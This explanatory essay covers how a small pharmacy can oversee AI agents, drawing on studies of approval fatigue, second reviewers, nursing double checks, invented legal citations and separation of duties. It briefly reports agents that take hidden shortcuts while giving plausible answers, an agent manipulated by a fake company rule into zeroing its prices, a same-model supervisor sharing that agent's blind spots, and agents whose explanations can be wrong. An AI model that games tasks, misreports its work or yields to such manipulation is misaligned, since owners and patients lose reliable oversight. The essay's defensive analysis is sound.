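Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way developers design agents is part of the problem. An agent produces long, fast-moving records of its actions in a form that suits the software, so users can't keep up and rely on quick judgments. The agent also does the work that used to keep the user's skills fresh. After a year of leaving claims to an agent, the pharmacy's owner may no longer recognise a wrong billing code. This is a version of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983, when she described how operators become less prepared to take over as a system does more.

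Repeated approvals may also create a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions. If they count a tired person's approval as a success, agents may drift towards confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve, which would make careful reading even less likely.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. They partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that explanations take attention to read and can make people trust a wrong answer more.

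The decline in skill seems plausible, and the radiologists' results fit the worry about trust. The feedback loop is more speculative because the argument includes no measurement of it in deployed agents. The argument also doesn't establish that total harm increases. If a better agent makes a tenth as many errors and its owner catches half as large a share of them, fewer errors reach patients. The owner's oversight has still become worse, which matters most when the agent fails in a new way.

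Several of the proposed remedies, such as rotating reviewers or assigning approval to someone who doesn't benefit from the result, require other staff. A person working alone can still take breaks, process some claims by hand each week, and decide on her own answer before looking at the agent's.

### What to send for approval

Approval requests should go to the owner when a mistake would be hard to undo or do serious damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that works this way. Its rules block dangerous actions outright and let low-risk actions through, so a person reviews only what remains.

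*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those seven actions. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked only 39.6 percent of the actions that went beyond the user's request.

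Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until the assistant made a request. When it asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it two times in three. A rule of "never" on private data would have blocked two of the seven unwanted actions without hindering the task, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. The sessions took about 11 minutes, too short to show much about fatigue, and Yan could not establish why this group approved more. Still, fewer requests did not make people more careful. The reduction in requests has to come from firm decisions made in advance, for example that no agent may ever send patient records to a new address.

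The wording of each remaining request matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests requests that look harmless alone but break an earlier instruction. Suppose the owner tells the claims agent that her accountant may see totals only. The agent builds a file from individual claims, including patients' names, and asks to send "report.csv" to the accountant. The recipient and the action are both permitted, so she has no reason to refuse unless she knows what went into the file.

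Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests when shown a short description of the action, 32.5 percent when shown the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2 percent when shown a single statement of the combined consequence. The difference between the last two rates could be chance, but the overall drop is substantial. However, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people also refused slightly more of the harmless requests. At 33 seconds each, 120 requests a day would take the owner 66 minutes, while 20 would take 11.

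Claude Code users reject plans at a high rate, so plans are worth asking about, and one plan can replace dozens of small requests. But an agent can still get the details wrong, as the ordering agent did when it had a good plan to restock metformin but entered the order incorrectly. The owner should therefore see the plan first and then the completed order, with the price and the number of bottles, before paying.

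The other agents need different approval rules. The claims agent can show her the day's claims together, with unusual amounts at the top, when she has time to check them. The message agent can answer questions about opening hours without her approval. She should check any reply about a dose against the patient's record before it is sent. If there are more of these replies than she can check properly, the agent should stop drafting them and pass the questions to her.

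## What a second reviewer adds

Even a rested owner with only a few requests to check will miss some errors because she can't recognise them. She may not know enough about the subject, she may have written the error into her own instructions, or the error may be in a step that the agent's summary leaves out. A second reviewer with different blind spots can help catch these errors.

### What a rested owner still misses

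*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, done for the research institute Data & Society. A team there tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary laboratory tasks. The team lets an agent finish, then examines its output and logs. The team members are experts whose job is to find the agents' mistakes, so approval fatigue probably explains little of what they nearly missed.

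One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory normally calculates an average speed for each fly and then averages those figures across the group. The agent instead used a single fly, for which it had plenty of data, to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first believed the agent had succeeded. They discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

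Something similar could happen in the pharmacy. Suppose the owner asks the claims agent to confirm that all 40 patients in a batch are still insured. The agent checks one member of each family and assumes the same for the rest. If everyone is insured that week, the summary is correct, no claim is rejected, and she has no reason to look further. She discovers the shortcut months later, when a claim is rejected because a patient's adult son has left the family policy.

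Other errors are visible only to people with the right training. The laboratory's lead researcher described one that can arise when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python, which numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB, which numbers it 1. Every label can end up one video frame away from the movement it describes, yet the code runs without an error message and the graph looks plausible. A biologist who had never used both languages would probably not think to check. The pharmacist is in the same position whenever an agent does work outside pharmacy, such as bookkeeping.

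The pharmacist's own instructions are even harder to check, because she judges the result by the same belief that led her to write them. The biologists argued about how much of the method to spell out for an agent. A short prompt left the agent to make its own assumptions, and in one small experiment it did a little worse with a short prompt. A long prompt took more work to write and risked giving away the solution the agent was supposed to find. Adding detail doesn't protect the pharmacist if her belief is wrong, because she would write the same mistake into the longer instruction.

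A reviewer could find missing steps by reading everything the agent did, but there is usually too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the record ran to 7,230 words, which takes about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking the agent to explain its work is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

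These cases show that capable people who are paying attention can miss a bad method when the result looks correct. The cases come from one laboratory and don't show how often agents make such errors. Passi and Singh conclude that oversight shouldn't depend on the user alone, and that organisations should give overseers time, training and access to independent review. The pharmacy's owner is both the organisation and the user, so she would have to find the time herself and pay an outsider for the review.

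### The chance that both reviewers miss

The value of a second reviewer depends on how often the two people miss the same faults. If one misses a share m1 of faults and the other a share m2, and their misses are unrelated, both miss a given fault with probability m1 × m2. If their misses are related, the formula needs another term:

chance that both miss = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 when one reviewer's miss doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 when both miss exactly the same faults.

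The formula is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation. For each fault, each reviewer scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The average product of the two scores across faults is the chance that both miss. Correlation is that average minus m1·m2, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)).

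Suppose the owner and the second reviewer each miss 20 percent of faults, and r is the correlation between their misses. With r = 0, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of faults, or 4 in 100. With r = 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 in 100, which is three times as many.

| Second reviewer's miss rate | Correlation with the owner's misses | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
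| 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 40% | 0 | 8% |
| 60% | 0 | 12% |

A reviewer who misses 60 percent of faults, independently of the owner, is as useful as one who misses 20 percent but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the owner's. For supplier bills, the owner might therefore gain more from a part-time bookkeeper than from another pharmacist with the same training. The bookkeeper would be almost no help with doses, because he would miss close to 100 percent of the faults there. The same formula applies if the second reviewer is an AI system.

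Reviewers with the same training as the owner add little after the second. Suppose that of every 100 faults, 10 are invisible to anyone with that training, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the other 90. One reviewer would miss 20 faults, two would miss about 11, and three would miss about 10. To get below 10, the owner needs someone with different training.

Reviewers' misses may be correlated because one reviewer told the other the answer or because both are reading the same misleading screen. Some faults are also hard to see, so even two people who never speak will tend to miss the same ones. Separating reviewers therefore doesn't bring the correlation r down to 0. But r can be negative when two people's knowledge is complementary. If each misses 20 percent of faults but never the same ones, r is −0.25 and no fault gets past both of them.

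When errors are rare, even a slight correlation between two people's errors makes them much more likely to get the same item wrong. In a letter to The Pharmaceutical Journal defending double checks, the retired pharmacist Malcolm Brown calculated that if the dispenser and the checker each make one error in 100 items, they both get the same item wrong once in 10,000. He acknowledged that this might be too simple. With a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives about once in 920.

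The formula also treats each person's miss rate as fixed, but people may relax when they know that someone else is checking. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a double check may shift responsibility between the checkers and reduce the attention each one pays. If both miss rates rose from 20 to 40 percent, with a correlation of 0.5, the pair would miss 28 percent of faults, compared with 20 percent for one careful person working alone.

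### Double checks on hospital wards

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, so nursing is a good place to see what a second reviewer achieves. In an independent check, the second nurse verifies the medicine without help from the first. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading the dose aloud and asking for agreement.

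Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of these (1.0 percent) received an independent check, 3,296 (92.5 percent) a primed check, and 231 an incomplete check or none.

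Where the hospital required double checks, they made no significant difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. The result is discouraging for primed checks, but it is imprecise because so few doses went without a double check. There were only 36 independent checks, far too few to judge whether they help.

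For another 1,577 doses the double check was optional, and nurses chose to do one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29 percent lower for the checked doses, and the potential severity of errors was lower too. Perhaps the nurses who asked for a check were more careful anyway. They may also have asked because something bothered them, which would have given their colleague a reason to look carefully. If so, the pharmacy's owner might do better to phone another pharmacist about the occasional odd request than to arrange a routine countersignature. Routine checks are also slow. At the study's average of 6.4 minutes each, 20 a day would take more than two hours.

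Research from other hospitals is limited. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies, three of which were of good quality. One of those three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did the required checks. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether the checks were independent.

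The randomised trials in that review appear more favourable to double checks. On three Australian wards for older patients, nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. However, the trial relied on voluntary reports for some kinds of error, and error rates fell on all the wards as it went on. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33 percent of the double-check group caught a wrong dose, compared with 9 percent of the single-check group. All of the double-check group caught a wrong drug, compared with 54 percent of the single-check group.

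The double-check group caught more wrong doses than adding a second nurse should achieve by itself. If each nurse misses 91 percent of wrong doses, two nurses checking independently should miss 83 percent (0.91 × 0.91) and catch 17 percent, about half the share that group caught. Chance may explain the difference in such a small trial. The two groups also handled different drugs, and the double-check group had insulin, which nurses may treat with more care whatever the rules require.

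Specialists disagree about what to conclude from this evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking* found insufficient evidence of a benefit, which does not mean there is none. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites it as evidence that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, accepts that good studies are lacking but defends the judicious use of independent checks. ISMP's position seems more reasonable, because hardly anyone has measured independent checks on real wards.

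Primed checks, by contrast, have been easy to observe. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* calls primed checks in children's units "performative at best" and attributes them partly to a lack of staff and time. One nurse saw no point in repeating the process for a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

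An owner who has approved the same refill for months could easily think the same way. Whenever she reads the agent's summary before the prescription, she is also a primed checker, because she has already seen the agent's answer. A second person who works from the same summary has the same problem.

Finding a second person is difficult even in hospitals. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and listed the lack of an available second nurse, interruptions and heavy workloads among the main reasons nurses skip the check. They recommend concentrating independent checks on high-risk medicines. A small pharmacy that can afford an hour of another pharmacist's time would do well to spend it on high-risk prescriptions, such as unusual doses for children.

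### Pharmacists who check their own work

In a 2019 survey, 47 percent of community pharmacists in Great Britain said they checked their own dispensing instead of having a second person check it, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Almost half of community pharmacists admit to self-checking their own dispensing*. The survey asked whether they ever did this, so the figure doesn't show how often. Most of those who self-checked cited lack of staff when asked what kept them from doing their job properly.

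A pharmacist who checks her own work acts as both reviewers, so her misses are likely to be highly correlated. Patient Safety Solutions attributes the difficulty of catching one's own errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for signs that one was right. The British regulator, the General Pharmaceutical Council, advises in *Focus on responding and learning when things go wrong* (2017) that a second competent person who took no part in assembling the medicine should do the accuracy check, but it gives no figure for how much this reduces errors.

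For pharmacists who work alone, the Council recommends a short mental break between assembling a medicine and checking it, so that they don't carry a mistaken memory into the check. This advice is best treated as untested, since The Pharmaceutical Journal cites no test of it. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies* (Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2022), seven experienced pharmacists suggested similar measures, forced breaks and switching between tasks, but the study left testing them to future research.

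A break before rechecking could still plausibly help with one kind of error. Suppose the owner picks up the 10 mg tablets when she meant to take the 5 mg ones. If she checks the box at once, she may see what she remembers picking up. After ten minutes on something else, that memory may be weaker, and she may actually read the label. But if she wrongly believes that the patient should have 10 mg, she will believe it just as firmly after the break, because the break doesn't give her the knowledge she lacks.

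The final check matters because little comes after it. Ashour and colleagues identified 88 possible errors in dispensing, 28 of them in the final check, and nearly all of those 28 would reach the patient with no later chance of correction. They also sorted possible remedies on a scale that ranks a measure higher the less it depends on people behaving well. Double checks were in the weakest group, below regular breaks and barcode scanning, which were in the middle group.

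Scanning and breaks work differently, though. A barcode scanner compares the box with the record and is unaffected by what the pharmacist remembers. Its errors are therefore of a different kind from hers, which gives a better result under the formula. It can't detect a wrong dose in the record.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings offer evidence of what happens outside experiments when one professional has to check an AI system's work. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and some lawyers have cited these cases in documents they filed. An invented case should be among the easiest faults to catch, since a lawyer only has to look it up. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving invented cases, 1,264 of them from 2026.

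Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions on AI-invented material. Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in it on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885, and lawyers were involved in 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

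The database doesn't record the size of a lawyer's firm, so Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked it up for 114 American cases decided up to 7 October 2025. The cases involved 129 firms and public offices.

| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| More than 25 lawyers | 11 | 8.5% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

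Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example from the firm name "Law Office of Jane Smith". The analysis is also more than a year old, and the number of American entries involving lawyers is now about five times as large, so the current shares could be different.

Solo lawyers therefore account for about half of the known cases, but nobody seems to have established whether this exceeds their share of filings. Pfefferkorn gives no figure for filings by firm size but describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so we should expect a large share. The right comparison would be with their share of filings prepared with AI, which is unknown and heavily affects the answer. If practices with up to 25 lawyers produced 90 percent of those filings, their 90 percent of the cases would be proportionate. If they produced 70 percent, their rate of invented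 citations would be almost four times that of everyone else.

The database can't establish whether solo lawyers file fabrications at a higher rate, because it covers only those that a court noticed and discussed, and Charlotin makes clear that it doesn't track the wider use of AI in filings. Even a proven higher rate would not show that the lack of a second reader was the cause, since small practices may also have less time or poorer access to legal databases.

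*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites several cases in which lawyers said they had been too busy to check. It also reports a test of eight ChatGPT models, released up to late 2025, on the same 92 drafting tasks. The best model from 2024 invented 1.23 percent of its citations, while the later GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 percent. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so their citations took more work to check.

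Having colleagues didn't reliably keep AI hallucinations out of legal filings. Pfefferkorn's list includes two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, and Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* adds the large New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In some of Pfefferkorn's cases, more than one firm worked on the filing, such as when a local firm submitted a brief that another had drafted. Several lawyers may have handled such a brief without anyone looking up the cases, and a second reader won't spot an invented case with a convincing name just by reading the text.

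A solo lawyer can expose a made-up citation by searching for it in a legal database, which the AI system didn't write. A pharmacy owner can likewise check the agent's summary against the original prescription. This works less well when the error is a matter of interpretation. A lawyer may find that a cited case exists and still not notice that it fails to support the argument, and a pharmacist may read an insurer's rule in full and still misunderstand it. For errors like those, they need someone who knows the subject better than they do.

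## Separation of duties in a firm of one or a few people

Separation of duties involves a second person before the work is finished, whereas a reviewer looks at it afterward. Someone who wants to steal has to recruit a colleague first, and the colleague who handles the next step may also notice an honest mistake.

### The four functions

Accountants usually keep four functions apart. Authorising means deciding that a transaction should happen. Custody means being able to move the money or goods. Recording means entering the transaction in the books, and reconciling means comparing the books with independent evidence, such as a bank statement or a stock count.

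The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) for federal managers, but other organisations may adopt it. It lists authority, custody and accounting as the duties to separate. *Why Segregation of Duties Is a Key Internal Control*, a guide from the accounting firm Sikich, adds reconciliation.

| Functions in the same hands | Fraud this allows | Mistake this can hide |
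|---|---|---|
| Authorising and holding money | Approving a fake supplier's bill and paying it | Paying a real bill twice |
| Holding money and recording | Taking cash and entering a smaller sale | Miscounting the till and changing the books to match |
| Authorising and recording | Cancelling a friend's debt and booking it as uncollectable | Ordering the wrong item and filing it under the right name |
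| Recording and reconciling | Inventing an entry to cover missing money | Misreading an invoice the same way both times |

### One supplier payment

Suppose the pharmacy's ordering agent can also pay bills and keep the books. On Monday it orders $3,200 worth of inhalers from the usual wholesaler. On Thursday it receives an invoice by email, apparently from the wholesaler, with a note that the company has changed banks. The agent finds the matching order, replaces the account number in the supplier record, sends the money and books $3,200 as paid to the wholesaler. At the end of the month it compares the books with the bank statement and finds no discrepancy, because both show $3,200 leaving on the same day, even though the money went to a thief.

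In a larger firm, the person who keeps the supplier records should phone the wholesaler, at the number already on file, before changing its bank details. The person who releases payments might wonder about a first payment to an unfamiliar account. The person who reconciles the books should compare them with the wholesaler's monthly statement, which still shows the bill as unpaid.

The pharmacy's first warning is probably a payment reminder from the real wholesaler. If it goes to the inbox that the ordering agent reads, the agent may reply that it has already paid and attach proof of payment. Honest mistakes can go unnoticed in the same way. If the agent ordered 144 bottles of metformin instead of 12, it would pay $1,152, record $1,152 in the books and find that the amount matched the bank statement.

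### Who loses a check on the owner

Separation of duties mainly protects owners from their employees, but it also protects other people who rely on the firm's records, which matters even when the firm has one owner. A pharmacist who owns her shop isn't stealing if she takes $200 from the till. But she could bill an insurer for a refill that the patient never collected, leave cash sales out of her tax return, or alter a record to hide a dispensing error. In a larger pharmacy, whoever files the claims might notice that nobody had picked up the refill.

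Most owners do nothing of the kind, but even an honest owner is worse off without a second person. If the claims agent has used the wrong billing code for a year, the insurer's auditor will find a year of overcharging, and the owner will have no witness that it was a mistake. Replacing a part-time clerk with an agent can make this worse, because a clerk may ask awkward questions or report her employer, while an agent will usually follow the owner's instructions.

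The owner is more exposed to outsiders, because a con artist who would have had to fool several employees may now need to fool only one agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small office shop run by an AI agent called Claudius. Wall Street Journal reporters later tried to cheat it, and the Greek newspaper To Vima carried their account. One reporter cited a fake company rule and told the agent to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and it ended up with a loss of more than $1,000. The reporters were trying to make it fail, and the models are now old. Still, one agent both set the prices and approved the purchases, so people who could persuade it could influence both.

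### Fraud in small firms

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners against their own organisations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss, at $126,000. The median was $110,000 for those with 100 to 999 employees, $100,000 for those with 1,000 to 9,999, and $123,000 for the largest.

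A loss of $126,000 does far more damage to a small firm than to a large one, but the gap between the medians is modest and has varied. According to the Journal of Accountancy (2018), the median loss in the 2018 edition was $200,000 for small businesses and $104,000 for larger ones, while in 2016 the two medians were equal.

The kinds of fraud differ more clearly between small firms and others. Billing schemes, such as payments to a fake supplier, appeared in 28 percent of small-firm cases and 18 percent of other cases. Check and payment tampering appeared in 18 and 8 percent, and skimming, which means taking money before anyone records it, appeared in 17 and 6 percent. Claims Journal (2008), covering an earlier edition, noted that check tampering is common where firms don't separate the duties for paying out money.

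Small firms also had far fewer controls in place when the fraud happened:

| Control | Fewer than 100 employees | 100 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| External audit of the accounts | 51% | 91% |
| Management review | 41% | 79% |
| Hotline for reporting fraud | 24% | 85% |
| Proactive data monitoring | 17% | 58% |
| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% |
| Job rotation or compulsory holidays | 8% | 32% |

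Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, internal audit 15 percent and management review 13 percent, though ACFE gives these figures only for organisations of all sizes together. Employees gave 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and suppliers 11 percent. A firm with few or no employees loses most of the employee tips and has no internal auditor. Tips from customers and suppliers exposed at most 14 percent of frauds (32 percent of 43 percent), and at the pharmacy, customers and suppliers now write to an agent. A patient who complains about a charge for medicine she never received may get a polite explanation from the message agent and give up. The owner can easily fix part of this by giving patients and suppliers an address that no agent reads.

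For these figures, ACFE asked its examiners to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and kept only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. Frauds that nobody noticed are missing, and so are most thefts too small to justify an investigator. A shop that loses $3,000 probably fires someone without an investigation, and leaving out such cases could by itself raise the median for small firms. The figures therefore don't measure how often small firms suffer fraud. The 100-employee cut-off also puts the pharmacy in the same group as firms with their own accounts department.

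ACFE's definition also leaves out the two problems that matter most here. A con artist who fools the ordering agent doesn't work for the pharmacy, and an owner who overbills an insurer isn't defrauding her own firm. The nearest evidence is on owners and executives who stole from their own organisations. Their frauds lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees, which fits the idea that few people are in a position to check the boss.

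Every control that ACFE studied was associated with lower losses. The median loss was $84,000 at firms with management review and $186,000 at firms without it. The controls probably caused some of this difference, but better-run firms may also have more controls. Firms that review their accounts will also find small frauds that other firms miss, which would lower their median loss even if the reviews prevented nothing.

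### Giving each function to a different agent

The owner could divide the work as a larger firm's accounts department does, replacing the ordering agent with four agents, one each to approve orders, pay bills, keep the books and reconcile them. Whether this separates duties depends on what each agent can do alone.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tests separation of duties by finding the smallest groups of participants who could bring about a given outcome. If a bank's case handler can pay a client directly, the smallest group is one person. If the handler can only request payments and a reviewer can only approve them, it is two. If the bank instead adds a second handler who can also pay directly, either handler can make the payment alone. Chen and colleagues call this replicating authority instead of separating it.

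For the pharmacy, the test is whether one agent can send $3,200 to a new bank account by itself. If all four agents log in with the owner's bank password, any of them can, and she has four ways to lose the money instead of one. So each agent needs its own credentials, and only the paying agent's should be able to move money.

A restriction on an agent also has to cover every other way the agent could get the same result. Chen and colleagues checked 599 possible outcomes in three coding agents. In OpenCode's planning mode, the main agent can't use the ordinary file editor, but all 537 outcomes possible in the normal mode were still possible because the agent could change files by typing commands or hand the job to another agent. Adding an AI reviewer to Gemini CLI did separate authority. In the mode with the fewest human confirmations, the average number of participants needed for an outcome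 rose from 1.01 to 1.99. This average counts the participants whose agreement is needed, regardless of how good their judgment is, so a reviewer that approves everything would count just as much.

Jing (2026) argues in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that a prompt telling agents to stay in their roles is a request and doesn't enforce anything. The software therefore has to enforce the separation. In the agent system *L3M* (2026), for example, an agent can pass permissions to agents it creates but never to itself, and an agent that prepares a letter can't send it.

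Two agents with separate credentials can still make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. In the second phase of the office shop, Anthropic added a supervising agent called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Neither agent objected when an employee proposed fixing a price for a January delivery of onions. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic concluded that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

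Using different models helps somewhat. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. On the main set of questions, errors correlated at about 0.91 between two runs of the same model and 0.59 between different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from three companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. These results suggest that an outside person adds more independence than another model, but they measure errors in estimates rather than missed faults, so they shouldn't be used in the joint-miss formula.

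*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests a situation closer to the pharmacy's. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two separate reviews by that same model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from combining two different models.

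The last difficulty is the owner's access. She needs to be able to overrule or stop every agent, so anyone who gets into her account can do the same. Her access also prevents the four agents from acting as a check on her. An insurer has little reason to trust a reconciliation by an agent that she can quickly reconfigure.

Separation of duties can fail among people too, because they can collude. GAO warns of this, and 49 percent of ACFE's cases involved two or more people. When several agents accept the same fake invoice, the effect is much the same as collusion, but without any intent. Dividing work among agents shouldn't count as having a second person, though it can still reduce ordinary mistakes. Anthropic thought that clear roles were part of why an agent that sold only custom merchandise did well.

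### Substitutes that auditors accept

When a firm can't separate duties, accountants accept compensating controls, which are substitute checks. GAO suggests that smaller organisations do extra reviews of their most important processes, check randomly selected transactions against their documents, count assets regularly and check reconciliations. Bonadio's *Addressing Internal Control Gaps* also lists management review and independent reconciliation, and adds automation and dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve. Automation is better suited to this role when the software follows fixed rules than when it is an AI agent that strangers can email.

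GAO expects managers to weigh the costs of controls against their benefits, but it doesn't accept cost alone as a reason to go without them. It prefers preventing errors to recovering money afterwards. It also points out that small organisations have an advantage because their managers are closer to the work.

The owner can do several of these checks herself, as long as she didn't do the work she is checking. That may make her better off with an agent than when she did everything by hand. If the agent drafts and books the inhaler order but only she can release the payment, the fake invoice has to get past both of them. Anthropic used a similar split in its shop, where Claudius had no access to the payment system and had to go to a person before buying anything. The owner should also get the bank statement directly from the bank, and she or an assistant can count the inhalers on the shelf.

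These checks protect her from her agents, but they don't protect an insurer from her or catch her own mistaken beliefs. Dual authorisation has the same limit in a firm of one. Approving a payment on a computer and again on a phone helps against a thief with her password, but the same person is still judging the payment both times.

### People outside the firm

For a real second person, she has to look outside. The choices differ mainly in what they can see.

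| Outsider | Would probably see | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper who reconciles each month | Bills paid twice, unfamiliar accounts, supplier statements that disagree with the books | Wrong doses, cash sales that never reached the books |
| Bank that confirms payments | A new recipient or an unusual amount | Whether the goods arrived or the price was right |
| Pharmacist at another firm | Odd doses, unsafe replies to patients | Payments, and mistakes that most pharmacists would make |
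| Part-time compliance adviser | Missing records, excessive permissions, practices that break a rule | Individual mistakes between visits |

A bookkeeper is the most useful of these for the supplier payment, as long as the statements come straight from the bank and the wholesaler. If the ordering agent collects and forwards them, the bookkeeper depends on the system she is checking. She also has to open some of the documents behind the totals, because the totals can balance even when the pharmacy's purchases are matched to the wrong documents. *FinBalance* (2026) tested AI bookkeeping on invented records. In one set of tests, 52 percent of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents.

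At a hypothetical rate of $60 an hour, a bookkeeper who works three hours a month would cost $2,160 a year. ACFE's typical billing scheme costs $6,400 a month and lasts 14 months, so a bookkeeper who stopped one after the first month would save 13 × $6,400 = $83,200. She would be worth her fee if the chance of such a fraud in any year were above 2.6 percent. The real threshold is probably higher, because ACFE's cases are the largest that its examiners handled and a small pharmacy would usually lose less.

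A bank has far less information to judge a payment by. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that an agent pays with credentials issued to it, so checking the payer's identity reveals nothing wrong. The bank sees the pharmacy's ordinary account paying a plausible amount. The bank can help by holding a first payment to a new account until the owner confirms it by phone. Such payments are rare enough that she may stop to think, and she can call the wholesaler before she answers. Banks and other financial institutions gave only 3 percent of the tips in ACFE's cases, so she shouldn't expect hers to notice a fraud on its own.

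Another pharmacist can judge what the bookkeeper can't. Two owners could each spend an hour a month reviewing the other's unusual refills and the replies from her message agent, without charging each other. They would need to respect patients' privacy, and each might be lenient because the other will be checking her work next.

The compliance adviser mainly helps by knowing rules that the owner has never heard of, like the employee who knew about the onion law. An adviser who comes four times a year won't catch a fake invoice that arrives between visits. But she may ask why one agent can both change a supplier's bank details and send the money, and that question would have prevented the loss.

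The owner can dismiss the bookkeeper and the adviser, and she can stop calling the other pharmacist, so none of them is a strong check on her if she is dishonest. Insurers and tax authorities have to rely on their own audits. For an honest owner, holiday cover may be the cheapest way to have someone else check the agents' work. A relief pharmacist who works through the refill queue for a week will see how the agents behave, and the owner can ask the pharmacist to write down anything that seemed strange.

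## What the EU AI Act asks of a small firm

The owner can mostly choose whether to bring in any of these outsiders, but the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, narrows that choice for some uses of AI. The Act dates from 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has amended it since 27 July 2026, mainly to postpone its strictest rules and simplify some of the paperwork.

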